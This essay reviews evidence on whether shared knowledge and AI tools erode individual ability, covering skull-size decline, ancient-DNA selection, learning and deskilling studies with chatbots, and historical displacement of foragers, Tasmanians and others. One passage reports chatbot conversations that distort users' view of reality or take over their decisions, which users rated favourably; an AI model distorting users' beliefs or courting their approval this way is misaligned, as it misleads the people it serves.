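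The true effect may well be smaller. Children who grow up with good food and good schools tend to be taller, have larger heads and do better on tests, so some of the correlation probably comes from their upbringing. Saniotis and colleagues also suspect that researchers who find no correlation often don't publish. Women's brains are about one standard deviation smaller than men's, yet women don't score correspondingly lower. This gap is roughly as large as the whole fall since the ice age, so it is strong evidence that a human brain can be a tenth smaller and work just as well. The evidence isn't conclusive, because men also have larger bodies on average, which may need larger brains to run them.

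Henneberg, who did more than anyone to document the decline in brain size, co-wrote the paper. He and his colleagues argue that it can't matter much, since people invented writing, mathematics and science while their brains were shrinking. That argument is weaker if Muthukrishna and Henrich are right about collective brains, because a society can then make great progress while its members become no cleverer, or even slightly less clever.

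The brain may have changed in shape as well as size, which a measure of volume alone would not show. Liu and colleagues (2014) compared Neolithic and living Chinese people and found that the brain had become lower but the frontal lobe, which helps with planning, had become wider.

Ancient DNA offers a more direct way to look for changes in ability, though it has its own problems. In *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026) searched for genetic variants that natural selection had made more or less common over the last 10,000 years. The study, from David Reich's laboratory at Harvard, combined new DNA from 10,016 ancient people with 5,820 published ancient genomes and 6,438 modern ones, according to the Broad Institute's *Massive ancient-DNA study reveals natural selection has accelerated in recent human evolution*. A variant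 can also become common because its carriers moved into an area, so Akbari developed statistical methods to separate selection from migration and chance.

The team found that selection had affected many hundreds of variants. They also added up the variants that predict various traits in people today, and some of these totals had shifted by about a standard deviation. According to the abstract, variants now associated with less body fat, a lower risk of schizophrenia and better cognitive performance became more common.

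This doesn't show that people in the region became cleverer. Researchers measured the effects of these variants in industrial societies, where test performance depends heavily on schooling. The same variants may have had quite different effects in a Bronze Age herder. Most genes affect several traits, and selection may have favoured these variants for their effects on disease or metabolism. Dutchen (2026) notes in *Massive Ancient-DNA Study Reveals Natural Selection Has Accelerated in Recent Human Evolution* that it is not yet clear what made each gene useful in prehistory. The study also covers only Europe and western Asia.

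But Europe is also where the evidence for shrinking skulls is best. If shared knowledge had made individual ability less useful there, the genetic variants that now predict high test scores should have become rarer, or at least not become more common.

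## Do people lose abilities when tools and other people do the thinking?

A person's abilities can change within a lifetime without any change in the size of their brain. People often use a tool, a record or another person in place of their own memory or reasoning, as when they write a shopping list. Psychologists call this cognitive offloading. If people get worse at whatever they offload, the growth of shared knowledge could have made individuals less competent even if human brains never shrank.

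Researchers cannot test the skills of Bronze Age potters, but they have run many tests on people who use AI. Learners who get answers from AI usually learn less than those who work alone. Learners who get hints or explanations often do as well as those who work alone, and sometimes better. There is much less evidence that experts lose skills they already have.

### Three things that people call deskilling

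A doctor who has read X-rays for 20 years may get worse at it through disuse after a computer takes over the reading. A medical student who has always had the computer may never learn to read X-rays at all, which some writers on medical training call "never-skilling". Other lost skills may not be missed. *Who's in Charge?* doesn't count it as disempowerment when people lose celestial navigation and gain GPS, because they can still see the world accurately and act on their own values.

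These claims need different evidence. To show that disuse has damaged a skill, researchers have to test experienced people before and after they start using the tool, without the tool both times. To show that people have failed to learn a skill, they can compare beginners who had the tool with beginners who didn't. Whether a skill is still worth having is partly a matter of values, so no experiment can settle it. It also depends on how often the tool fails and what else the skill supports. A calculator can add fractions, for example, but a pupil who never understood fractions will probably struggle with algebra.

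Whether people have lost a skill or never learned it also matters in the long run. A lapsed expert can probably recover a skill faster than a beginner can learn it, and can teach it to others in the meantime.

### Why good work done with AI proves little about the person

Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, a review of the evidence, sets out the measurement problem with a few symbols. Let Y be the work a person produces with the tool, such as an essay or a program. Let K₀ be what the person could do unaided at the start, and K₁ what they can do unaided after using the tool for a while. What they have learned is

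ΔK = K₁ − K₀

Y doesn't appear in this equation. A student's essays can improve greatly whether ΔK is positive, zero or negative, so researchers can't infer its sign from the essays. They have to take the tool away and test the student again. Ideally they use new problems and wait a while first, because people often do well straight after practice but have forgotten most of it a week later.

Claims about lost ability also need a comparison group. In an invented example, an hour of practice alone raises a pupil's score by 10 points, and an hour of practice with AI raises it by 6. Using AI leaves the pupil four points lower than practising alone would have, but still better at maths than before. Most of the experiments that newspapers describe as AI making people worse are of this kind. The AI users ended up behind the others, but they didn't necessarily lose any ability they had before.

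People often remember things longer when practice is harder, because they learn largely by searching their memory and finding their own mistakes. Psychologists call such helpful obstacles "desirable difficulties". A tool that removes them makes the task easier but may also remove much of the learning, so people may perform better while learning less.

People are also bad at judging how much a tool helps them. Rozenblit and Keil reported in 2002 that people overestimate how well they understand everyday devices, and something similar seems to happen with AI. *Cognitive Debt*, an anonymous review paper, describes a trial by the evaluator METR in which experienced programmers took 19% longer with early-2025 AI tools but believed they had been 20% faster. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study with logic puzzles, people's speed with AI was too high an estimate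 of their speed without it. When they later worked alone, those who had asked for help managed 3.42 correct items a minute, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't. But participants chose whether to ask, so part of the gap may be because weaker solvers asked more often.

### Search engines, GPS and schools

In 2011 Betsy Sparrow and colleagues reported that when people expect to be able to look facts up, they remember the facts less well but remember better where to find them. Later attempts to replicate these findings have had mixed results. Even if the effect is real, it looks more like a sensible change in what people bother to remember than a failing memory.

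*Cognitive Debt* cites a 2020 study by Louisa Dahmani and Véronique Bohbot, in which people who had used GPS more over their lives had somewhat worse spatial memory. The correlations were between −0.20 and −0.22, so GPS use accounted for less than 5% of the variation in spatial memory. *Cognitive Debt* also says a follow-up confirmed that GPS *caused* a steeper decline. Following drivers over time can't establish this, because people whose memory for places is fading have a good reason to use GPS more.

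The main evidence that relying on others need not cause a loss of ability comes from schools. Pupils rely heavily on other people's thinking, since none of them invents long division, yet they leave school able to do more alone. Schooling raised test scores in Norway and among the Tsimane, for example. So relying on others for knowledge can't be what makes people less competent. People rely on both teachers and accountants for arithmetic, but a teacher makes them practise it.

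Chatbots can do either job. Much of the research on AI and learning comes down to which one they are doing.

### Learners who get the answers

The best-known experiment, reported in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), involved nearly 1,000 pupils at a large high school in Turkey in the autumn of 2023. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the pupils came from about fifty classrooms in the ninth to eleventh grades and had four 90-minute maths sessions. One group practised with their usual materials, another had a GPT-4 chatbot that behaved much like ordinary ChatGPT, and a third had a version of that chatbot with input from teachers, which guided pupils with hints rather than just giving the answer.

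Fan reports that pupils with the ordinary chatbot did 48% better than the control group on the practice problems but 17% worse on the later exam, when nobody had AI. Those with the hint-giving version did 127% better in practice, and their exam scores were not detectably different from the control group's.

These percentages are relative. If the control group had averaged 40 out of 100 in both the practice and the exam, pupils with the ordinary chatbot would have averaged 59 in practice and 33 in the exam. Pupils with the hint-giving version would have averaged 91 in practice and about 40 in the exam. A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have thought that both chatbots had worked very well.

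Both chatbots used the same model, so the experiment is good evidence that the way a tool gives help affects what people learn. It is weaker evidence that hints are beneficial. Hints seem to have prevented the harm, but the pupils who received them more than doubled their practice scores without doing measurably better in the exam. The experiment also covered only one school and at most a few weeks' topics, and it used a model that is now far out of date.

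In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) looked for the same effect in adults after a single short session. They ran three experiments with 1,222 Americans recruited online. In the first, some people solved 12 fraction problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar, and others solved them alone. The assistant already had the solutions, so people could get one by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the sidebar without warning and gave everyone three more problems. The AI group solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while the other group solved 74% and skipped 11%.

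Much of that gap probably comes from how the researchers excluded participants. They dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with AI could solve three without knowing any maths. The rule removed 26% of the control group and only 3% of the AI group, so the control group lost its weakest members. Liu and colleagues noticed this and ran a second, larger experiment that screened everyone with an unaided test beforehand. The gap shrank from 17 points to 6, with the AI group scoring 71% and the control group 77%, and the difference in skipping was no longer significant. In a third experiment, on reading comprehension, people who had used AI answered 76% of the test questions correctly, while those who had not answered 89% correctly.

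In the second experiment, the researchers also asked people how they had used the assistant:

| How people used the AI | People | Test problems solved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mainly for answers | 189 | 65% |
| For hints or clarification | 82 | 76% |
| Not at all | 37 | 89% |
| Control group (no AI available) | 277 | 77% |

Offering AI lowered the average score by about 6 points, but nobody knows how much of this depended on how people used it, such as whether they asked for answers or hints. The 37 people in the third row ignored the AI, so they had almost the same experience as the control group, yet they scored 12 points higher. They must have been keener or better at fractions to begin with. The initial test found no significant difference between the groups, but it had only three easy problems and would have missed many differences. If people who ignore AI differ from other people, those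 who ask it for answers probably do too.

It's also unclear what these people lost. Ten minutes is too short for anyone to forget how to add fractions. They had missed some practice, and perhaps they were less willing to try once the help was gone. Payment didn't depend on correct answers, so they lost no money by giving up. Liu and colleagues suggest that quick answers change people's sense of how long a task should take, which makes unaided work feel slower and asking again more tempting. If so, the effect could build up with daily use, but the researchers tested people only once, immediately afterwards.

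### Programmers learning something new

Professionals can be beginners too, because they have to keep learning. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers, more than half of whom had at least seven years' experience, to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used. Half could ask an assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

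The group with AI scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, or about 15 percentage points, although the paper gives it as 17%. They weren't significantly faster either, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the AI. The score gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, which makes sense because people without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them.

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six groups:

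| What they did | People | Average time | Quiz score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Had AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had AI write everything | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had AI find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
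| Had AI write the code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

Weighting these groups by size gives an average score of about 51% for AI users, which implies an average of roughly two-thirds for people without AI. So the seven who asked only about concepts learned about as much as people who had no AI, and took less time than most of the other AI users. But the groups are tiny and self-selected. The score of 86% comes from only two programmers, so it is weak evidence.

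The overall difference is more secure, because the researchers randomly assigned who would use AI and announced their plan in advance. They also tried to stop cheating. In two early trials on another recruitment site, between a quarter and a third of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. Less careful online experiments may well have the same problem, which would make the effect of AI look smaller than it is.

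Since the quiz came straight after the task, it can't show whether the gap lasts. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) tested 55 students twice. Just after the session, 85% of those who had worked alone could accurately recall a line of their own code, compared with 48% of those who had used AI. At the later test, 41% of the AI users couldn't recall any line, compared with still only 4% of the others. Few people would expect to remember code they didn't write, and remembering a line doesn't show that someone can program. But the students who had worked alone also did better on the whole retention quiz both times.

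Fan describes a trial by André Barcaui with 120 students and a surprise test after 45 days, which seems to be the longest delay in any of these experiments. Students who had unrestricted use of a chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower than those who had studied in the traditional way. Annoyance at losing the tool can't easily explain a gap that is still there after six weeks.

### Brain scans of essay writers

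The study that attracted the most attention is also one of the hardest to interpret. Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab recorded the brain activity of 54 people as they wrote essays over four months. One group used ChatGPT, another used a search engine, and a third used neither. Their paper, *Cognitive Debt*, reports that the ChatGPT users had weaker connections between brain regions in the frequencies associated with attention, felt less ownership of their essays, and could not accurately recall what they had written.

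Less brain activity during an easier task is expected and isn't a sign of harm. People's brains presumably also do less when they take a taxi than when they drive. More worryingly, ChatGPT users' brains still seemed less engaged when they later wrote without it. But the comparison group had spent the earlier sessions practising unaided essays and the ChatGPT users had not, so the two groups would probably have differed even if ChatGPT had done no damage. The study was also small, with 54 people split into three groups of about 18.

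A larger experiment on essays, with 117 people, found no such harm. According to Fan, students with ChatGPT wrote better essays and showed no detectable difference in how much they had learned about the subject, though they checked their own work less as they wrote.

### When AI improves what people can do alone

Several experiments found that people with AI learned more. In one, reported by Fan, Contractor and Reyes gave some of 211 people an AI assistant, then tested everyone unaided and under supervision. Those given the assistant scored 0.27 standard deviations higher, and most of the gain remained a week later. This modest effect would move an average student to roughly the 61st percentile. People who used the assistant to explain concepts gained most, while those who had it write text for them lost their gains once they no longer had it.

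A trial by Kumar and colleagues reversed the usual roles by having 968 participants practise responding to people with empathy and an AI comment on their attempts. Participants had to practise because the AI never did the task for them. They improved by 0.98 standard deviations on most measures, which is a very large effect for a training exercise.

Even fixed explanations can help people learn. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* describes an experiment in which 274 people worked on maths problems with help written by ChatGPT, help written by human tutors, or none. People given ChatGPT's help improved by 17%, and those given none improved by 1.85%. The gains from ChatGPT's help and the tutors' help did not differ significantly. Almost any decent worked solution is better than nothing, though, so an advantage over no help is easy to achieve.

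Older tools did not always hinder learning either. In *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (2023), some beginners trained with a program that wrote code for them. Once it was removed, they did about as well as the other beginners, and a week later they did slightly but not significantly better. They may have kept up because they also had to modify code by hand during the training.

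More effort doesn't always help students learn, because a student who is completely stuck learns little from struggling. In a semester-long trial with 329 students, some received feedback that told them what to change and others received only questions to reflect on. The students who got direct advice were far more likely to revise their work, apparently because beginners often didn't know what to do with the questions.

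Fan suggests the results are mixed because people learn when they do the thinking themselves, whatever tool they use. This explanation fits nearly all the evidence here, but Fan calls it a strong candidate, not an established fact. Researchers have randomly assigned chatbots and types of feedback, but no experiment in the review randomly assigned how much of the thinking a person did. It is hard to see how one could, because pupils who are determined enough can get answers out of a chatbot meant for hints, and curious pupils can learn even from one that gives answers.

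The quality of the research is another reason for caution. One review of 56 studies found that only 21% had enough participants to detect the effects they were looking for. A pooled analysis in mathematics education estimated an average benefit of 0.42 standard deviations, with a plausible range from 0.13 to 0.72, but reported that journals had probably published favourable results more readily than unfavourable ones. The press may similarly have favoured reports of harm.

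### Do experts get worse?

The evidence above is about learning. The main study of whether people lose skills they stop using is about colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Their detection rate is the share of examinations in which they find at least one. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021 and used it on some days but not others. It compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and after the introduction. The adenoma detection rate in these examinations fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 19 doctors had almost 28 years' experience on average, so they had learned the skill long before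 AI arrived.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, then followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. They found no significant loss and no lasting gain. (Yuichi Mori was an author of both studies, so this isn't a quarrel between rival camps.)

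| Share of examinations with a finding | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Poland, experienced doctors | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The Norwegian figures count polyps of at least 5 mm, not adenomas, so the levels can't be compared between the countries. The changes over time are still informative.

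Doctors at the Polish clinics found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations with AI (the table's middle column), compared with 28.4% before they had it. The rate for all examinations after the AI arrived was 24.0%. If the doctors had merely come to rely on the AI, they should have done at least as well with it as they had before. The drop in AI-assisted examinations isn't statistically significant on its own, but it suggests that something else had changed at the clinics.

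A heavier workload and a different mix of patients could explain the drop in detection. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second. Doctors in a hurry find less, and patients from a waiting list may differ from the usual ones. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for the patients' age and sex, but couldn't adjust for haste because they had no record of how long each examination took. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a review for American specialists, also considers the lack of examination times important.

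Some of the fall may be a return to normal after some doctors had an unusually good autumn. The rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five female doctors and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 male doctors, and the centres that started highest fell furthest, as would be expected if chance had raised the earlier rates.

The two studies can also both be right. In Poland, the doctors were still using AI on other days when researchers measured their unaided work, while in Norway the AI was permanently gone. A doctor who is used to seeing a green box around each polyp may look less carefully on a day without boxes, and start looking carefully again once it's clear they aren't coming back. Pedersen and colleagues suggest something like this. In that case the Polish doctors had lost attention rather than skill, which would still matter to their patients. For people with 28 years' experience, a loss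 of attention after three months with AI is more plausible than a loss of skill.

The Norwegian result doesn't prove that AI is harmless. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland. The less experienced doctors practised for well over a year between the first and last measurements and might have been expected to improve, so the lack of change could mean that they learned less than they otherwise would have.

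*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence on deskilling only in the Polish study. A three-year Japanese study that Pedersen and colleagues mention found that unaided detection held steady after AI arrived. Loss of skill among experienced doctors is plausible but unproven, and the current evidence does not justify generalising to experts as a whole.

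### What happens outside experiments

Experiments can measure how AI affects people who use it as instructed for an hour. Effects over several years are harder to measure, because people choose how to use it and the available records cover only parts of what they learn.

*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website where people practise competitive programming, from 2018 to 2025. Among ordinary users, those whose practice records showed stronger signs of reliance on AI improved more slowly. This pattern didn't appear among users on the rosters of two elite contests, and some of those who had shifted most towards AI-style practice did better in competition without AI. The study suggests that contests that ban AI select for people who learn from it over people who let it do their practice. This is plausible, but the study covers a very unusual population,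 and losing interest in programming might cause people both to improve slowly and to turn to AI.

Mathematics pupils are a more typical group. *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, a working paper by Rismanchian and colleagues, used 3.2 million interactions on a learning platform. As Fan summarises it, pupils spent less time on the kinds of problem that AI can easily solve after ChatGPT came out. Their scores fell on later supervised tests and rose on unsupervised ones, which is hard to explain unless many of them used AI on the unsupervised tests. FutureEd, which covered the paper on its release in June 2026, points out that a single study can't settle how much pupils use AI or how much it harms them.

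Records of chatbot use are much larger but less informative. Anthropic examined 574,740 conversations between students and its chatbot Claude, and found that in about 47% the student gave an instruction and took the result with little further discussion. Some of these students were probably avoiding work they needed to do, while others may have already known the material and wanted to save time. The records don't include a later test, so we can't tell the two groups apart.

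*Who's in Charge?*, which Duvenaud co-wrote, comes closest to the question of influence. It used Claude to classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, looking for cases in which the chatbot might give users a false picture of reality, make moral judgements for them, or take over decisions that ought to reflect their own values. An example is a user who has the chatbot write their messages to a romantic partner and sends them unchanged.

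Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorting the user's view of reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At 100 million conversations a day, that would still be 76,000 cases daily. Signs that a user had adopted such a distortion or acted on it were rarer, at 0.048%, but the researchers regard this as a minimum because people seldom come back to report their regrets. Users also gave the riskier conversations more approval than average, which is worrying if companies train their models on what users like.

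Moderate and severe cases were most common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at around 8%. They made up less than 1% of conversations about software development, which accounted for about 40% of all use. The experiments on skill nearly all involve fractions, code or essays, which are at the low end of this range. So researchers have mostly measured a loss of competence in different areas from those where they have found people handing over their judgement. The two can happen separately, since a programmer who forgets how to use Trio can still form her own opinions, and someone who lets a chatbot decide whether to leave a marriage may be as capable as ever.

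Liu and colleagues nevertheless present their results as cognitive evidence for gradual disempowerment, arguing that people who lose the ability and motivation to think for themselves will play a smaller part in society. The link may exist. Shen and Tamkin describe it most concretely, arguing that people who can't read code or find errors in it can't supervise the AI that writes it. But none of these studies measured whether participants had less say at work, in politics or anywhere else, and solving three fraction problems after a 13-minute session is a very different outcome. Kulveit and colleagues' argument is about whether people are needed, so it doesn't depend on anyone becoming less able.

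## What happened to peoples who met a more capable society?

A people can lose its land or independence to a stronger neighbour even if its members are as able as ever. The fourth step in the argument from precedent is that more capable societies displaced less capable ones. Here, "more capable" means commanding more energy, people and techniques, not having better minds. Neanderthals had larger brains than the people who replaced them, and a convict shipped from Britain to Tasmania in 1820 would have soon gone hungry on land where Aboriginal Tasmanians lived well. "More capable" also can't mean "the side that won", because the claim would then be true by definition.

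A society can be more capable because of how its people organise themselves. Henrich told Patel that about 6,000 years ago, one group of hunter-gatherers spread out of northern Australia over seven-eighths of the continent. They had rules about marrying people who spoke other languages, and their communities gathered for months at a time to initiate young men. The gatherings bonded the communities and gave them time to exchange tools and teach each other. In Henrich's terms, they had a larger collective brain, though they foraged like the people whose territory they took over.

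### Foragers who left few descendants

Europe's first farmers came mostly from western Turkey and the Aegean. They differed enough from Europe's foragers that geneticists can estimate how much of a skeleton's ancestry came from each group. Olalde, Altena and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Lasting Lower Rhine-Meuse forager ancestry shaped Bell Beaker expansion* that farmer ancestry usually replaced 70–100% of local ancestry between 6500 and 4000 BC.

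Britain is near the top of that range. Brace, Diekmann and colleagues (2019) compared DNA from six British foragers and 67 early farmers. The farmers arrived between 3975 and 3722 BC and reached every region studied within about four centuries. On average, 74% of their ancestry came from the Aegean. The rest came from foragers, mostly on the continent, where the farmers' forebears had children with them on the way to Britain. Early farmers in Spain already had a similar mix. British foragers added at most about 10% to this, and perhaps nothing in Wales or south-west and central England. The only clear sign of recent mixing comes from western Scotland, where two people from Raschoille Cave had forager ancestors about four generations back.

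Foragers lasted longer in Denmark. Allentoft, Sikora and colleagues (2024), in *100 ancient genomes show repeated population turnovers in Neolithic Denmark*, found that one population had lived there for about 4,500 years with no detectable immigration. Farming arrived about 5,900 years ago, more than a thousand years after it reached central Europe, and people's ancestry, their diet and the local vegetation all changed abruptly. The new farmers had 10–35% forager ancestry, which is high for Europe, but most of it came from foragers outside Denmark. Only some of the farmers, mostly those who lived after 5,400 years ago, had ancestry from Denmark's own foragers, and it made up less than about 10% of their total ancestry.

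The Danish foragers knew about farming. *The impact of farming on prehistoric culinary practices throughout Northern Europe* concludes that foragers in Denmark and northern Germany probably obtained dairy foods from farming neighbours before any farmers moved in. At least one forager also changed his way of life. Dragsholm Man, who died at about the time the farmers arrived, had purely forager ancestry but a farmer's diet and grave goods. People like him could evidently join the new society, but few can have done so, or their ancestry would be more common in later generations.

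Allentoft and colleagues don't know how the rest disappeared. A low share of forager ancestry can't settle the question, because it can arise without farmers killing or expelling anyone. Suppose that 5,000 foragers and 5,000 farmers live in one region and don't intermarry. The number of foragers stays level while the number of farmers grows by 17% a generation, the advantage that settled Agta families might have over mobile ones. After 15 generations, or about 400 years, there are over 50,000 farmers, and foragers make up 9% of the population. If the groups then merge, everyone has about 9% forager ancestry, the same share that a massacre in the first year could have left.

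Brace and colleagues suggest that Britain may have had few foragers to begin with. They add that the farmers had spent two thousand years learning to farm in northern and western Europe. Either would help explain why the two groups mixed so little. Numbers may also help explain the Danish delay. Allentoft and colleagues think that rich fishing may have supported enough foragers to keep farmers out for a time, and that these foragers may have been used to fighting.

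### When farmers were replaced in turn

The farmers of both countries were later largely replaced too. In Denmark, their ancestry was dominant for only about a thousand years, until people descended largely from herders of the steppe north of the Black Sea arrived. Local farmers contributed just 3–18% of the later population's ancestry. In Britain, Olalde and colleagues estimate that newcomers who used Bell Beaker pottery replaced 90–100% of the local farmers' ancestry after about 2500 BC.

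These newcomers may not have been more capable. Both sides farmed or herded, and the farmers whom the newcomers replaced in Britain had built Stonehenge. Allentoft and colleagues point to violence at the time of the Danish change, but also to widespread plague and signs that populations in central and northern Europe had already shrunk. If disease had emptied much of the land, a group with no great advantage could have filled it.

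The speed of the change in Britain is also uncertain, because its farmers cremated their dead in the centuries before the newcomers came, and cremation destroys DNA. *The return of the Beaker Folk?* (Armit and Reich, 2021) offers two hypotheses, "Beaker Colonisation" and "Steppe Drift". Monuments are little help in choosing between them, because people kept building and using the old ones for about two centuries, so a visitor to Stonehenge in 2300 BC might not have noticed that its builders' descendants were disappearing.

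### Foragers who became farmers

Where farming began, most foragers weren't displaced. *Genomic insights into the origin of farming in the ancient Near East* (Lazaridis, Nadel and colleagues, 2016) analysed DNA from 44 people who lived between about 12,000 and 1400 BC. The first farmers in what is now Israel and Jordan got about two-thirds of their ancestry from people like the Natufians, foragers who had lived there before them, and the rest from people related to farmers in Turkey. Early farmers in western Iran also descended from local foragers.

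These groups were roughly as different from one another as Europeans and East Asians are today. If a single farming people had spread by driving foragers out, the first farmers of the Near East would have been much more alike. Lazaridis and colleagues conclude that farming spread faster than people did. *The genetics of an early Neolithic pastoralist from the Zagros, Iran* supports this with the genome of a woman who lived in a goat-herding village about 10,000 years ago. Her people most resembled foragers from the Caucasus. Other studies suggest that farmers also had a local origin in central Turkey (Feldman, Fernández-Domínguez and colleagues, 2019, *Late Pleistocene human genome suggests a local origin for the first farmers*) and in East Asia (Yang, Jia and colleagues, 2026, *Early Neolithic genomes suggest a local origin for millet farmers*).

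The Near Eastern foragers had advantages that the British ones lacked. The wild ancestors of wheat and barley grew around them, and the shift to farming took thousands of years, so no village was ever far ahead of its neighbours. No group was yet large enough to overwhelm them. These cases are therefore good evidence that people can take up a more productive way of life without being replaced, but weak evidence about what happens when another society is already far ahead.

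### Foragers who held out

Some European foragers lived near farmers for thousands of years. Mittnik, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *The genetic prehistory of the Baltic Sea region*, found no farmer ancestry among foragers east of the Baltic until about 3000 BC, though these foragers had taken up pottery long before. After herders arrived from the steppe, foragers in the north-east of the region went on hunting and fishing for nearly a millennium with hardly any interest in their neighbours' animals, according to *Parallel worlds and mixed economies*.

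Baltic foragers eventually merged with the newcomers instead of vanishing. Mittnik and colleagues found substantial forager ancestry in the region's Bronze Age people, and Lithuanians, Latvians and Estonians still have more of one type of forager ancestry than any other Europeans.

The usual explanation is that farmers didn't much want the land. *Diet, cuisine and consumption practices of the first farmers* describes the south-eastern Baltic as poor for crops but rich in fish and game. People there took up farming 1,500 to 2,500 years later than their southern neighbours, starting with animals and adding crops only around 1300 BC. The lower Dnipro valley in Ukraine is another exception. *Genetic continuity, isolation, and gene flow* reports that one population lasted there for 4,000 years, until the end of the Neolithic.

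People in the wetlands around the lower Rhine and Meuse borrowed selectively from farmers. Olalde and colleagues studied 112 people who lived between 8500 and 1700 BC in what is now the Netherlands, Belgium and western Germany. Farmers settled the fertile soils to the south around 5500 BC. People in the wetlands kept hunting and fishing but added some crops and livestock. About half of their ancestry still came from foragers some 3,000 years after forager ancestry had dwindled in most of Europe.

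The mixing differed by sex. The Y chromosome passes from father to son, and all 43 men from the earlier farming periods had types common among foragers. But 50 of 71 lineages of mitochondrial DNA, which is inherited from the mother, came from farmers. Olalde and colleagues infer that forager communities took in women from farming communities, who probably brought knowledge of farming with them. The DNA can't show whether those women came willingly, but in either case the foragers gained the knowledge without losing control of the territory.

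This arrangement ended around 2500 BC, when a population with 82–87% new ancestry appeared in the wetlands. Some of its members, or their close relatives, then crossed to Britain and replaced the farmers there. Poor farmland had long protected the wetland people from their earlier neighbours, but it did not protect them from these later arrivals.

### Neanderthals

Neanderthals disappeared from Europe about 40,000 years ago, a few thousand years after modern humans spread there. Henrich thinks Neanderthals were at a disadvantage because they lived in small groups, as their DNA shows. Some researchers also think modern humans had bows or other projectile weapons, but Henrich stresses that nobody knows what gave them their advantage.

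Neanderthals may have died out without being outcompeted by a more capable society. In simulations that Krist Vaesen and colleagues published in 2019, inbreeding and bad luck could wipe out populations as small as the Neanderthals' without any competitor. Other researchers blame sudden swings in climate or diseases that modern humans brought with them. Interbreeding also played some part, since people outside Africa today have about 2% Neanderthal ancestry. If 1,000 Neanderthals had joined 49,000 modern humans, their descendants would also have 2%, so the figure is compatible with absorption as well as extinction. Several of these causes probably worked together, which makes Neanderthals a poor example of greater capability winning.

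### Tasmania

Written records make the causes much clearer in Tasmania, where Britain founded a colony in 1803. About 4,000 Tasmanians lived there, by the estimate Henrich uses, and by 1830 there were more than 20,000 colonists. The colonists wanted the open grassland where Tasmanians hunted kangaroos, because it was also good for sheep. They had little use for Tasmanian workers because Britain sent convicts to the colony.

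The worst fighting, which historians call the Black War, lasted from the mid-1820s to 1831 and killed over 200 colonists and probably at least 600 Tasmanians. In 1830 the governor sent some 2,200 men across the settled districts in a long line to drive the Tasmanians onto a peninsula, but they caught only two people. A negotiator, George Augustus Robinson, then persuaded most of the survivors to move to Flinders Island, where disease killed many of them. About 200 people went into exile there, and 47 were still alive in 1847. Epidemics may also have killed many Tasmanians before the war, but there are too few records to say how many.

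Tasmanians copied what they could. They had no dogs before the colonists came, but within a few years they were hunting with packs of them. Some also learned to use guns. But they had only about 30 years, and a few thousand people couldn't have built the ships, foundries and farms that the colonists' strength depended on.

Sealers on the islands of Bass Strait needed Aboriginal Tasmanian women, who were expert at catching seals and seabirds. The sealers abducted many of them and bartered for others. Many of today's Aboriginal Tasmanians, who number in the thousands, descend from these women. Being needed helped some families survive, but it gave the women little say in how they lived.

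Even if Henrich is right that Tasmanians lost their more complex tools because they were isolated, those tools would hardly have saved them from British colonization. Aboriginal Australians on the mainland had hundreds more kinds of tool and also lost most of their land, because Britain had far more people and industry than either people. Writers who treat Tasmania as a warning about lost skills tend to conflate the loss of tools with the later colonization.

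### Japan and the Cherokee

Japan is the best-known example of a country that kept its independence by copying more capable societies. Matthew Perry arrived with American warships in 1853 and demanded that Japan open its ports. Within five years Japan had signed treaties that restricted its tariffs and exempted foreigners from its courts. A new government took power in 1868, at the start of the Meiji era. It abolished the regional lords' domains and introduced compulsory schooling and conscription. Many of its leaders spent nearly two years touring America and Europe to study factories, schools and parliaments. The government also hired foreign engineers and teachers at great expense, and replaced them with Japanese ones as soon as it could.

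Japan defeated China in 1895 and Russia in 1905. Foreigners came under Japanese law in 1899, and the country regained full control of its tariffs in 1911. Japan had closed much of the gap in about 50 years, mainly by learning techniques others had already developed.

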